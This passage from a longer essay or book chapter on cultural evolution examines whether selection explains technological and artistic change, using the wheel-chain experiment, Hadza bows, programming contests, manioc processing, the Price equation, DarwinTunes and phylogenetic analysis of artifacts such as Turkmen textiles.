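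Comprehension matters because it gives good designs a way to become common without copying. If every fisher can see for herself that large hooks are better, large hooks will recur in each generation even if nobody imitates anyone else. Godfrey-Smith thinks that selectionist accounts of culture are much weaker if people choose intelligently enough. He reports that Boyd, Richerson and Henrich think individuals understand little, at least about complex tools. Sterelny is less convinced, because people learn much of their skill through teaching and apprenticeship, in which they do understand a good deal.

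This makes the foresight objection partly an empirical question about how well people understand the things they make and improve.

### Wheels that improved without better theories

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in 2019 in a micro-society experiment discussed in Springer Nature Communities' *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. They gave French students a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and on where its centre of mass was at the start. The students formed 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous person's last two wheel configurations and their speeds. Students earned more if they did well and if the next person did too.

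The average speed on a student's last attempt rose from 124 metres an hour for the first person in a chain to 146 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap. After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which of each pair would be faster. Their understanding did not improve along the chains, as the first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth 4.5.

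In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, and their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 32 received one that covered only one of the two relevant factors, 18 received one that covered neither, and 6 received one that covered both. People with a one-factor theory understood that factor better and the other one worse, apparently because they tried only wheels that fit the theory. Bad foresight can therefore narrow the range of variants people try without improving those variants.

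The experiment shows that a design can improve without its makers understanding it any better, but not that their changes were blind. The students mostly built wheels with the centre of mass in the middle or in the upper right quarter, where it gives a better start, so they had useful intuitions even though they did poorly on the test. Derex and colleagues acknowledge that these intuitions sped up the improvement. Five people with five attempts each could hardly have improved the wheel so much by moving the weights at random.

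Critics think understanding matters much more than the experiment suggests. Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, argue that cumulative technology depends mainly on technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical things will behave. Weinstein and Baldwin (2020), in *Causal learning in CTC*, question Osiurak and Reynaud's reading of the evidence but welcome the emphasis on causal understanding. Osiurak and other colleagues then repeated part of the wheel experiment, and this time the participants' understanding improved along with the wheels. Derex and colleagues have answered that they never denied that reasoning plays a role. They denied only that technology must improve in step with understanding. One clear case is enough to show that it need not, so the replication doesn't refute them, but it does suggest that the flat understanding scores in the original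 experiment are not a general rule.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as understanding. Someone may have a good intuition about where to put a weight but be unable to choose between two pictures of wheels. The type of object matters too. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* describes people who designed baskets they had never made before and improved them over later attempts, even when working alone. It attributes this to causal reasoning, but adds that reverse engineering is much less plausible when an object's workings are hard to see.

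### What bow makers know

Students with an unfamiliar wheel may not be typical of people who depend on their tools. The Hadza of northern Tanzania hunt with bows, and boys as young as three start making their own. According to *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (ASU News, 2021), Jacob Harris and Brian Wood, working with Robert Boyd, interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps. They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow took more strength to draw, or if its string sat further from the wood. They compared the answers with engineering research.

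The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others. Older men did no better than younger ones, and no one stood out as much more knowledgeable than the rest. Some features of the bows seemed to come from custom rather than from attempts to improve performance. So decades of making and using a bow don't necessarily teach someone how it works, although these men make bows that kill a wide range of animals.

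Harris concludes that complete understanding isn't necessary, but he also says that the rival theories are not mutually exclusive, because bow makers did understand some key features. The study establishes that people can maintain a sophisticated design despite gaps in their knowledge, but the interviews can't show how the bow came to be as good as it is. The people who introduced a feature may have understood it better than today's makers do, or may have had no idea why it worked.

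### Small changes and large leaps in programming

Programmers usually know far more about their code than the students knew about wheels, so they are a better test of the objection about engineers. In *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) analysed 47,967 entries to 19 contests that the software company MathWorks ran over 14 years. Each contest set a problem too hard to solve exactly in the week available. Once the organizers' system had scored an entry, anyone could see its score and code, and copy or build on the code.

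In the programming contests, the best solution scored on average 40 times better than the first, but only about 6% of entries beat the leading score at the time. Contestants wrote their programs deliberately, knowing the problem and able to see the current leader's code. Some entries may have been tests or jokes, so the share that fell short isn't an exact measure of how often foresight fails. But the results show that skilled people who aim for improvement can still produce many variants for selection to sort.

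Miu and colleagues divided the entries into tweaks, which closely resembled the current leader, and leaps, which didn't. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one overall, and by 16 to 1 among entries that took the lead, so a tweak was about five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. Leaps that did so brought larger gains, averaging 0.0033 on a standardized scale, against 0.0003 for successful tweaks. Leaps therefore supplied roughly 40% of the total improvement, although they made up only 6% of the successes.

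This counts against the view that culture improves only by tiny steps, but it does little to support the objection. Successful leaps look like the work of insight alone only if the failed ones are ignored, and foresight was least reliable for leaps. Among entries that failed to take the lead, the more original ones generally did worse, and some did far worse.

Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, found that the people who contributed most switched between copying and innovating as the situation required, rather than habitually doing one or the other. In these contests, however, everyone could see immediately from exact scores which variant was best. Makers of most tools have to judge success from noisy experience, and for some techniques they may not be able to judge it at all.

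### The manioc that waits two days

The most famous example of a technique whose benefit seems invisible is the way the Tukanoan people of northwest Amazonia prepare manioc. They grow very bitter kinds, whose roots release cyanide. To make a bread called casabe, women peel, wash and grate the roots, then rinse and squeeze the mash to separate the fibre from the starch and liquid. They boil the liquid at once for a drink, but store the starch and fibre at least overnight, and ideally for 48 hours, before combining and baking them.

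According to measurements Lewens reports, the bread retains 7.6% of the root's original poison if the cook bakes immediately, 7.4% if the cook waits 24 hours, and 3.2% if the cook waits 48 hours.

Henrich made this case well known in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016). A cook can taste that the early steps work, because the manioc becomes less bitter. The final wait doesn't make it any less bitter, and the remaining poison acts so slowly that nobody would connect an illness with the bread. A clever cook might therefore skip the two-day wait and gradually poison her family. In Henrich's view, people are safer copying the whole procedure without asking what each step is for, and cultural evolution can produce better practices than people would work out for themselves.

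Some evidence supports this. When the anthropologist Darna Dufour asked Tukanoan women why they grew such poisonous varieties, they said that their mothers and grandmothers had done so. Experiments also show that people copy steps with no apparent use. In one, children who watched an adult get a sticker out of a transparent box tended to repeat even the actions that plainly did nothing, while chimpanzees skipped them. But this kind of copying preserves useless steps as well as useful ones. *Variation matters* describes a woman who always cut both ends off a ham before roasting it, as she had seen her mother do, although her mother had done it only because she never had a big enough pan.

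Lewens accepts that Tukanoan women learn the procedure mainly from their mothers, and that it accumulated over generations. His main objection is that copying can explain why a step persists but not why anyone adopted it. Henrich imagines a primate that sharpens a stick for catching termites, and others copy it because they can see that the sharpened stick catches more. But if waiting two days has no visible benefit, the first woman to try it had no reason to do it again.

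Henrich suggests that people learn unconsciously from the successful, the prestigious and the healthy, and Lewens finds problems with each. Suppose a woman forgets her mash for two days and bakes it anyway. To become healthier than her neighbours, she would have to keep forgetting it for years and avoid every other illness that could hide the benefit. Her neighbours would then have to copy how she makes bread, rather than how she walks or wears her hair. Prestige can't help if nobody knows who removes the most poison. Brand and colleagues found that players of an online quiz used information about who had been copied most only when they couldn't see actual scores and being copied was a sign of having done well.

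That leaves success, which for a bread maker most obviously means making good bread. Tukanoan people say that the wait gives casabe a sourdough taste and an open texture, and that bread baked straight away is thin. Women try one another's casabe at communal meals, and some are known for making it well. Many people and other animals like fermented food, and the taste for it may go back to the common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas. Lewens therefore thinks that women could have adopted the wait because they preferred the result. At least one woman also knew something about the wait's effect on the poison. She told Dufour that she fed grated mash to her chickens only after storing it, because fresh mash could kill them.

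The measurements are a further reason to doubt that selection for health produced the wait. Leaving the mash for one day lowers the poison level only from 7.6% to 7.4%, and nearly all the benefit comes on the second day. If a cook had started by waiting one day, her neighbours would have had no reason to copy her for her health, even if they could have judged it perfectly. Taste could have led cooks to wait a second day, provided that one day of fermentation already made the bread taste a little better.

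Lewens's explanation is a reconstruction, and parts of it rest on what a few people told one anthropologist. It also leaves a role for luck, since other peoples who eat bitter manioc process it less thoroughly and suffer the effects, perhaps because they like a different kind of bread. But Lewens's explanation answers the question that Henrich's account leaves open, and it keeps the most convincing part of that account, that people can preserve a life-saving step without knowing that it saves lives.

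It also makes Campbell's reply seem more plausible than it did for Kekulé. If a liking for sour food spread among our ancestors because fermented food was safer, then earlier selection gave the cooks a useful guide. By aiming for tastier bread, they could also get safer bread. The variation they produced was directed with respect to taste but largely blind with respect to poison, so asking whether a technique arose blindly makes little sense unless we specify which of its effects we mean.

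### How much blindness selection needs

Selection can act on directed variation as long as people try different things and are wrong often enough for sorting to make a difference. Whether sorting by people who know what they want should be called selection is a separate dispute, but we can estimate how much sorting occurs.

In the model of the arrow makers, everyone tries to copy the best person in the group. The change in skill per round is the sum of how far the average learner ends up above or below the teacher and how far the best learner ends up above the average. The second part is *β* ln *N*, where *β* measures how much learners differ and *N* is their number. With 50 learners and *β* equal to 1, it is 3.9, regardless of how skilled the learners are.

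If foresight lets the average learner surpass the teacher by 1, skill rises by 4.9 per round, and choosing the best learner still accounts for about four fifths of the gain. If foresight also leads everyone to nearly the same solution, so that *β* drops to 0.1, skill rises by only 1.4, and choosing the best learner accounts for just over a quarter of that. In this model, selection loses its importance when people's predictions agree, not simply when they are good.

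The foresight objection is therefore strongest where everyone uses the same reliable method. Engineers who apply the same formula to the same bridge will get the same beam thickness, so selection among their beams will explain almost nothing. The objection is weakest where well-informed people disagree, as the programmers did. Yet even their contests became less diverse as people copied the leader, which left less variation for selection to act on until somebody made a successful leap.

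Complex designs probably need some guidance, because random changes rarely improve them. The amount left to selection can differ between parts of an object. For example, two engineers may calculate identical beams but disagree about whether to build a beam bridge or an arch.

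## When choosing what to copy counts as selection

A deliberate choice between the beam bridge and the arch can count as selection, even though it is unlike a lion catching slow antelopes, because Darwin took the word from people who choose deliberately. *On the Origin of Species* (1859) begins with breeders of pigeons, sheep and other domestic animals. Breeders with a definite goal, such as a shorter beak, mate the birds that come closest to it and then do the same with the young. Darwin called this methodical selection. He quoted the breeder John Sebright, who said he could produce any feather on a pigeon in three years but needed six for the head and beak.

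Darwin thought unconscious selection had mattered more than deliberate selection. People who keep animals try to own the best ones and breed from them. They don't mean to change the breed, but over decades it changes. In one of his examples, two owners had kept flocks of Leicester sheep from the same stock pure for more than fifty years. Neither meant to create a new variety, but the flocks came to look like different breeds.

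Pigeons form a Darwinian population whether or not a breeder chooses which of them reproduce. Lewontin's conditions don't restrict why some individuals leave more offspring than others, so a breeder who prefers short beaks is as much a part of the pigeons' environment as a hawk is.

People choosing which tools or methods to adopt resemble breeders choosing which pigeons to mate. But unlike a breeder, someone who chooses a method also has to produce the new version of it, and she may alter it or work it out without copying anyone. So before we call her choice selection, we need to know whether her version descends from an earlier one, and how much of the change in a population comes from choosing rather than from altering.

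### Three rules for choosing a behaviour

Abrantes sets out Godfrey-Smith's comparison of three rules that people might use to decide what to do next. Someone who imitates her best neighbour adopts the behaviour of whichever neighbour did best. Someone who copies the common adopts whatever most of her neighbours do. Someone who follows the best-response rule works out what would have been the best thing to do, given what her neighbours did, and does that.

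Suppose nine fishers live on a square grid, and each can see the neighbours who live next to her, including diagonally. The table gives each fisher's method and yesterday's catch in baskets:

| | West | Centre | East |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | net, 4 | net, 5 | line, 7 |
| Middle | net, 3 | net, 2 | net, 4 |
| South | line, 8 | net, 3 | net, 5 |

Behaviours can have parents if each fisher copies her most successful neighbour, unless her own method did at least as well. The fisher in the middle of the grid then takes up a line because the south-western fisher caught 8 baskets with one. If the south-western fisher had caught 8 baskets with a spear, the middle fisher would have taken up a spear, so her line has a definite parent. Across the whole grid, the line that caught 8 baskets has three offspring, the line that caught 7 has two, and the seven nets have one between them. The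 number of fishers using lines rises from two to seven. Successful behaviours have more offspring, and the offspring resemble their parents, so the behaviours form a Darwinian population. Godfrey-Smith notes that one instance of a behaviour can become the ancestor of a branching tree of later ones.

If everyone copies the most common gear among their neighbours, all nine fishers end up with nets, although the lines caught more. The fisher in the middle sees six nets and two lines. She would still have chosen a net if any one of the six net users had used a line instead, so none of their nets is the parent of hers. Under majority rule a single neighbour usually makes no difference, whereas an apprentice who averages ten jars is at least slightly influenced by each.

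Under the best-response rule, the fisher in the middle might work out that a trap would catch the most because there are already so many nets in the water. If she knows how to make a trap, she will use one, even though nobody nearby has a trap that hers could descend from. If she works out that a line would catch the most, she will fish the same way as two of her neighbours, but she would have chosen a line whether or not they were using one. Her neighbours influence her choice because their fishing crowds the water, not because she copies them.

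Godfrey-Smith imagines biological evolution gradually making people smarter, so that they first copy whatever behaviour is common, then imitate their most successful neighbour, and finally work out the best response themselves. The pool of behaviours would be Darwinian only in the middle stage. On this view, intelligent choice supports selection only while people rely on one another's results.

Godfrey-Smith treats copying the most common behaviour as a rule that ignores success. Abrantes objects that people often can't tell which behaviour works best, and the majority's choice may then be the best available guide. Lewens gives the example of a novice gardener deciding whether to grow tomatoes in a greenhouse. The season has just started, so she has no crops to compare, but if her neighbours have learned by trial and error, the most popular method is probably a good one. That makes conformity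 a sensible rule for her, but it doesn't give her method a parent, and Abrantes doesn't dispute that part of Godfrey-Smith's argument.

Smart choices may also help selection indirectly. According to *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, Godfrey-Smith thinks a Darwinian approach can still explain how complex traits arise when people transmit behaviour intelligently. Once a useful variant has spread to many people, one of them is more likely to discover the next improvement.

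Real people often follow none of the three rules. *Maintenance of prior behaviour can enhance cultural selection* reports that participants in social learning experiments mostly keep doing what they were already doing. On the grid, this would slow the spread of lines but not necessarily prevent it, since others can still copy a fisher who sticks with a successful line.

### The Price equation

A fisher who copies her neighbour's line may also make it longer. George Price's equation separates the two sources of change, the choice of model and the alteration. For a population of knife blades, it reads

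Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

The terms are as follows:

- *z* is the length of a blade, and Δz̄ is the change in average length from the old blades to the new ones.
- *w* is the number of copies that a blade leaves, and w̄ is the average of *w*.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance between copies and length. To calculate it, we multiply each blade's difference from the average length by its difference from the average number of copies, and then average the products. It is positive if longer blades tend to leave more copies.
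- Δ*z* is the average difference between a blade and its own copies. E(*w*Δ*z*) is the average of this difference after multiplying it by the number of copies, because an alteration to a popular blade affects more of the next generation.

The first term on the right measures selection and the second measures transformation. Dividing by w̄ keeps the result the same if every blade leaves twice as many copies.

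Suppose half the blades measure 10 cm and leave 0.5 copies each on average, and the other half measure 14 cm and leave 1.5. Everyone who copies a blade makes the new one 0.5 cm longer than the old. The average length is 12 cm, and the average number of copies, w̄, is 1. Short blades are 2 cm below the average length and 0.5 below the average number of copies, and −2 × −0.5 = 1. Long blades are above both averages by the same amounts, so their product is also 1. The covariance is therefore 1, and selection adds 1 cm. Transformation adds (0.5 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.5)/2, or 0.5 cm.

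The total is 1.5 cm, which we can check directly. A hundred old blades leave 25 copies of 10.5 cm and 75 copies of 14.5 cm, and these average 13.5 cm.

The same total can arise without any selection, or even against it:

| Which blades people prefer to copy | Copies per 10 cm blade | Copies per 14 cm blade | Added by each copier | Selection | Transformation | Change in average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
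| Long ones | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 cm | 1 cm | 0.5 cm | 1.5 cm |
| No preference | 1 | 1 | 1.5 cm | 0 cm | 1.5 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Short ones | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 cm | −1 cm | 2.5 cm | 1.5 cm |

An archaeologist who knew only the average blade lengths could not tell these three histories apart. The full set of blades would help a little, because the first history leaves mostly long blades and the second leaves equal numbers of two sizes. But real copiers don't all add the same amount, which makes these patterns harder to distinguish.

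The equation is an identity, so it holds for any trait we can measure in both generations, provided that every new blade has a parent among the old ones. It doesn't predict what the next generation will be like or show why long blades leave more copies. Daniel Nettle, in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, treats the covariance as selection itself, rather than as a sign of it. This is too broad by Godfrey-Smith's causal requirement. If people copied long blades only because the traders who carried them had better boats, the first term would still be 1 cm, although nobody had chosen a blade for its length.

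### Nettle on selection and transformation

Nettle used simulated songs to show how easy it is to mistake transformation for selection. Each simulation had 1,000 singers over 20 generations, and every learner learned from five singers. The songs varied in how predictable they were, and predictable songs are easier to remember and sing. In the first simulation, singers with predictable songs attracted more learners, who copied them accurately on average. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, singers with unpredictable songs had the most prestige and attracted the most learners, but the learners simplified the songs enough to more than offset this.

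The songs became more predictable in all three simulations, and the graphs of the change look almost identical. A historian who saw songs becoming easier to sing might infer that people had selected the easy ones, but in the third simulation the opposite was true. The inference is safer for genes because copying rarely changes them in a consistent direction, so the transformation term is usually close to zero. Nettle suspects Darwin made the same mistake when he attributed the success of short, easy words to selection, since speakers may have shortened long ones instead.

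Some experiments have measured the selection and transformation terms separately. Eriksson and Coultas, whose work Nettle describes, studied how disgusting details spread through stories. Participants favoured disgust both in the stories they chose to read, which measures selection, and in the changes they made when retelling the stories, which measures transformation.

Nettle nevertheless thinks transformation shapes culture more than selection does. His main evidence comes from transmission chains, in which each participant reproduces what the previous one produced. Everyone has exactly one successor, so selection between participants is impossible. Yet such chains have produced grammatical regularity and rhythms like those common in the world's music, often within a few generations.

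This is good evidence that some features of culture need no selection, but the experiments may favour such features. We would expect people with limited memories who fill gaps with something obvious to produce regular grammar and simple rhythms, but the same process would probably ruin a clock. The wheels in the experiment by Derex and colleagues improved along a chain, but each student had five attempts. A student who went back to her fastest arrangement before changing it again was selecting among her own attempts. The selection term is zero if we count students, but may not be if we count attempts.

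Nettle would reserve the word "Darwinian" for populations that have clear, one-way lines of descent and in which selection plays a prominent part in producing good design. He sees a reasonable case for giving up the analogy with genes and building theories of culture from cognitive science instead. He doesn't think giving it up would make earlier results wrong, and he allows that researchers may reach the same conclusions whether they start from the analogy or from cognitive science. He worries that people remember the analogy and forget the qualifications, so they look for selection whenever they see improvement.

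### Who counts as offspring

El Mouden, André and colleagues, in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, adapt the Price equation to culture by changing only the meaning of *w*. It now measures a person's cultural influence, which depends on how many people learn from her and how strongly she affects their traits. An apprentice who takes 70% of her style from one master and 30% from another might add 0.7 to the first master's score and 0.3 to the second's. Nettle, who later expressed doubts, helped build this framework. Baravalle and Luque (2022), in *Towards a Pricean foundation for cultural evolutionary theory*, go further and propose a version of the equation as the fundamental law of the field.

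The split between selection and transformation depends on whether we count each teacher's pupils or the copies of each method. Suppose two kayak builders, one using method A and the other method B, attract ten pupils each. All the second builder's pupils learn B, but six of the first builder's pupils find A too hard and learn B from somebody else. Method B goes from half of the teachers to 80% of the pupils. If we count each teacher's pupils, there was no selection, because both teachers had ten, and the whole change is transformation, because it comes from pupils who ended up unlike their teachers. If we count copies of the methods, B left 16 and A left 4, and the whole change is selection.

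Richerson and Boyd prefer to count pupils. Lewens explains their reasoning with an example of deer that all have the same number of young, most of which are fast because of a quirk of genetic inheritance. Biologists would not usually call the resulting change selection. So Richerson and Boyd use the term "biased transmission" when learners favour a method because it is easier or more useful, and keep "cultural selection" for cases where the method attracts learners to the person who uses it. Mesoudi tends to count both as selection. His *Cultural selection and biased transformation* (2020) instead distinguishes variants becoming more common because people favour them from variants changing because people alter them. This disagreement is mostly about words and does no harm if theorists specify what they are counting.

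Lewens's more serious objection applies even after we have decided what to count. The equation treats an item's productivity and its resemblance to its offspring as separate facts, but in culture we often have to use the resemblance to decide which items are offspring, as with the smith's hammers.

Rejection is a particularly awkward case. Suppose there are again a hundred blades, half of 10 cm and half of 14 cm. A hundred young smiths each study a 14 cm blade, two smiths to a blade. Seventy-five of them make a 14 cm blade. The other 25 dislike the blade they studied and make 10 cm blades, like the ones they remember from home. The average length rises from 12 to 13 cm.

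If all hundred new blades count as offspring of the blades the smiths studied, selection adds 2 cm and transformation subtracts 1 cm. If the 25 short blades instead count as offspring of the old short ones, selection adds 1 cm and transformation adds nothing. Lewens finds neither kind of answer satisfactory. The first counts blades as offspring of the long ones even when people made them different in reaction to the long ones. The second decides parentage partly by resemblance, so it no longer measures productivity separately from resemblance.

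The equation can also give a clear but misleading answer. In another of Lewens's examples, popular bakers have invented a technique for light cakes, while bakers with few followers use one that produces heavy cakes. Each follower ends up with the same technique as the baker she admires, so the average cake becomes lighter. The followers may have copied every movement from videos. Or talented bakers may admire other talented bakers, and each follower may have worked out the technique for herself. The numbers are identical in both cases, so the whole change counts as selection under the equation, but Lewens doubts that the second case is really selection.

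He is right about that case, but the problem is that we filled in the equation wrongly. If the followers would have baked the same cakes whatever their heroes did, the heroes' techniques have no offspring, and we should not have included links between the generations in the calculation. The Price equation can divide up a change only after we have established who copied whom. Lewens accepts that theorists can use the equation strictly where productivity and resemblance are easy to separate, for instance when they count the biological children of people with a learned skill. Elsewhere, he thinks they should use the terms "cultural selection" and "cultural fitness" more loosely.

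Conversation doesn't fit the model of one-way inheritance well, for a different reason. Nettle describes two people who develop a theory together, each repeatedly revising it after hearing from the other, so that neither is simply the ancestor or the descendant. We could count drafts of the theory instead of people, since a later draft can't influence an earlier one. But if each draft draws a little on hundreds of earlier papers and conversations, it has too many parents for the count to mean much. Nettle thinks the model fits the basic sounds of a native language better, because children learn them early and without debate.

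### Music bred by its listeners

When a computer program breeds a population, the parents of each member are known. Bob MacCallum and colleagues at Imperial College London created such a population, called DarwinTunes, whose members were short loops of music. The first loops were random collections of notes, and The Conversation's *Artificial selection on Music and on Rappers* describes each as a jarring cacophony. Visitors to a website rated loops on a five-point scale from "Can't Stand It" to "Love It".

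According to Inside Science, the population contained 100 loops at any time. Whenever listeners had rated 20 of them, the program discarded the 10 with the lowest ratings and paired the other 10 at random. Each new loop combined material from two parents, with some random mutations. By the time MacCallum reported the results, 6,931 listeners had made 85,533 ratings over 2,513 generations, and the program had produced 50,480 loops. That is fewer than two ratings per loop, so one listener's rating often decided whether a loop had offspring.

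The loops met Lewontin's three conditions by design. They differed, the popular ones had more offspring, and the offspring inherited their parents' material. Like Darwin's unconscious breeders, the listeners favoured what they liked at the moment, without needing a future style of music in mind. They could not add anything of their own, such as a better bass line.

*On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012) reports that listeners who didn't know which generation a loop came from preferred the more evolved ones. According to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, the loops' average appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* reports that their harmony and rhythm also moved towards what people generally find pleasant in Western pop music.

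In *Evolution of music by public choice* (2012), MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues applied the Price equation to their own loops and attributed most of the plateau to less faithful transmission, rather than to listeners no longer caring what they heard. Transmission probably became less faithful because mixing and mutating two good tunes often spoils both, while doing the same to two random noises does little harm. Selection would then still favour better music, but faulty inheritance would offset its effect, much as the singers in Nettle's third simulation undid the effect of their own preferences.

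DarwinTunes shows that listeners' choices can turn noise into something people enjoy, without a composer. It doesn't show that ordinary music evolves this way, because musicians change what they hear on purpose. Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012) made this point in a published reply and called for research on the relative strength of transformation and selection. In a separate experiment by Ravignani and colleagues, people copied drum patterns from one another in chains, with transformation but no selection, and the patterns still came to resemble rhythms found in music around the world. Either process can therefore produce music-like features on its own, but neither experiment shows how much each has contributed to real songs.

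Listening to music counts as selection in the evolutionary sense only when it affects which music is copied. *‘Evergreen’ songs as an experimental model for studying cultural evolution*, an editorial, uses the term more broadly, calling every listening event an act of selection, including replays, recommendations and personal playlists. In DarwinTunes, ratings affected reproduction because the program bred new loops from those rated highly. Replaying an old recording only helps to keep it in use. If musicians record their own versions of a song or model new ones on it, the song has offspring, perhaps because it is popular. A song that people replay for fifty years but nobody imitates has lasted without reproducing.

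## Whether artifacts have separate lines of descent

Every new loop in the DarwinTunes experiment had two parents, both from the same population of 100. Outside the experiment, a musician can combine a rhythm from one continent with a melody from another, or revive a style that nobody has played for a century. Many critics think the comparison with organisms fails because species stay apart after they split, while cultural traditions keep rejoining.

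In 1948 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber wrote that the tree of life only divides, but in the tree of culture "the branches also grow together again, wholly or partially, all the time". In 1987 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that separate animal lineages hardly ever merge, but an artisan might need only five minutes with a foreign snowshoe or bow to capture what another people had achieved. *On the shape and fabric of human history* (Gray, Bryant and Greenhill, 2010) quotes both passages and describes later critics who rejected family trees of cultures altogether.

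In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur gave a reason to expect such merging. He argued that new technologies combine earlier ones and later become components themselves. A jet engine combines a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine, each of which had its own history. Arthur accepted that variation and selection can refine a technology once it exists, but he didn't think small changes to piston engines could have added up to a jet engine. If he is right, separate lines of descent merge whenever someone invents something important.

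### Many parents, distant sources and revivals

The objection combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

Having more than one parent doesn't exclude something from a Darwinian population, since antelopes have two, but artifacts can have many more. Developers can merge several AI models into one, and *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of artifacts that AI agents made and extended, found that some had accumulated many ancestors.

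Another claim is that traits cross between distant lineages, which can happen even when an artifact has one main parent. A builder may copy her teacher's kayak but copy the paddle from a foreign trader's. Such crossing makes it hard to draw a family tree of kayaks, but her teacher's boat is still clearly the parent of hers.

Critics also point out that abandoned designs can return, unlike extinct species. If a builder copies a hundred-year-old kayak she finds in a museum, her boat has a definite parent, but the two generations are a century apart.

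### Inferring a tree from four axes

Whether lines of artifacts really merge more than lines of organisms is partly an empirical question. To answer it, researchers have borrowed a method that biologists use to work out how species are related. Suppose an archaeologist finds four axes:

| Axe | Hole for the handle | Flared blade | Steel edge | Carved grip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
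| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | No | Yes |
| D | No | No | No | No |

The method, called parsimony, selects the tree that needs the fewest changes. If A and B form one pair and C and D the other, the hole, the blade and the edge each change only once, on the branch between the pairs. The carved grip changes twice, because B and C share it without being a pair, which brings the total to five. Pairing B with C needs seven changes, and pairing A with C needs eight, so the archaeologist chooses the first tree.

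The retention index measures how well the traits fit the chosen tree:

retention index = (*g* − *s*)/(*g* − *m*)

Here *s* is the number of changes on the chosen tree, *m* is the fewest that the traits could need on any tree, and *g* is the number they would need if all the axes were equally closely related. Each of the four traits needs at least one change and at most two, so *m* is 4 and *g* is 8. The index is (8 − 5)/(8 − 4), or 0.75. It would be 1 if every trait fitted the tree perfectly. An older measure, the consistency index, is *m*/*s*, or 0.8 here.

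The extra change in the grip could mean that one maker borrowed the carving from another, that two makers thought of it independently, or that one revived an old custom, and the index is the same in all three cases.

### Turkmen carpets and forty-two data sets

*Investigating cultural evolution through biological phylogenetic analyses of Turkmen textiles* (Tehrani and Collard, 2002) applied the method to designs that Turkmen tribes had woven since the 18th century. Most Turkmen were nomadic herders until tsarist Russia defeated them in 1881. They then settled and came to depend more on the market. Before the conquest, branching descent accounted for about 70% of the resemblances among the tribes' textiles. It remained the main process afterwards, though borrowing accounted for an additional 10%. We would expect roughly this if weavers mostly learned at home but saw more of one another's work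 once they sold it.

The figure of 70% is less exact than it looks. It seems to come from the consistency index, which was 0.68 for the older designs. That index is a ratio of changes, not a share of resemblances, and it tends to be high in samples with few groups, such as this one, which had six.

Collard, Shennan and Tehrani (2006), in *Branching, blending, and the evolution of cultural similarities and differences*, compared how well 21 cultural and 21 biological data sets fit a tree. They reasoned that if borrowing dominates culture, the cultural sets should fit worse. The cultural sets covered things such as Neolithic pottery, Apache and Pueblo houses, and puberty rites, and the biological sets covered animals such as lizards, seals and bees. The average retention index was 0.59 for the cultural sets (range 0.42 to 0.78) and 0.61 for the biological sets (range 0.35 to 0.94), and the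 difference between the averages was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence against the view that cultural lines of descent are always tangled. But the near tie between culture and biology depends on which biological data are included. Ten of the 21 biological sets consist of DNA, and they average only 0.51. The other eleven describe anatomy or behaviour, which seem more like the features of houses and pots, and they average 0.69. Compared with those eleven, culture is somewhat less tree-like, though it still has considerable tree-like structure.

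The baskets of Californian Indians are a more direct reason for caution, because they fit a tree well even though weavers probably copied their neighbours. Their retention index was 0.71, among the highest of the cultural data sets. But an earlier study of the same baskets had found that the distance between communities explained their similarities better than language did, and Collard and his colleagues accepted that borrowing had probably dominated in this case.

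### How borrowing can produce a good tree

This could happen with the four axes. Suppose a written record shows that B's and C's makers learned from one master, who carved his grips, while A's and D's makers learned from another, who didn't. A's maker then invented the hole, the flared blade and the steel edge, and B's maker copied all three. The tree that pairs B with C, matching their makers' training, has a retention index of only 0.25. An archaeologist who lacks the record will pair B with A and get 0.75. When makers borrow several traits together, those traits can support a convincing tree that doesn't match who learned from whom.

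In *Simulating Trait Evolution for Cross-Cultural Comparison*, Nunn, Arnold and colleagues (2010) tested whether the indices can detect borrowing. They simulated societies on a grid. In each round, a society could die out, settle an empty neighbouring cell, pass traits to its neighbours, or change by itself. The researchers set different rates for each process in 5,000 simulations, so they knew how much borrowing had occurred.

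The retention index depended mainly on how fast traits changed. When traits change often, unrelated societies develop the same ones by chance, and the tree fits badly even if nobody borrows anything. Fast change may also explain the DNA's low scores. Borrowing made little difference. In pairs of runs that were identical except for borrowing, the index, calculated on the true tree, averaged 0.38 with borrowing and 0.41 without it. In more than a third of the pairs, borrowing did not lower the index.

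High scores were more informative. The 50 highest, all above 0.6, mostly came from simulations with little borrowing, though four had a good deal of it. Nunn and his colleagues concluded that a high index usually indicates descent, while a low one could mean either borrowing or rapid change. By that standard, about half of the 21 cultural data sets show good signs of descent and the rest are inconclusive. However, traits in these simulations were borrowed one at a time, so the results don't show that a high index rules out borrowing traits in packages, which is probably the best explanation of the baskets.

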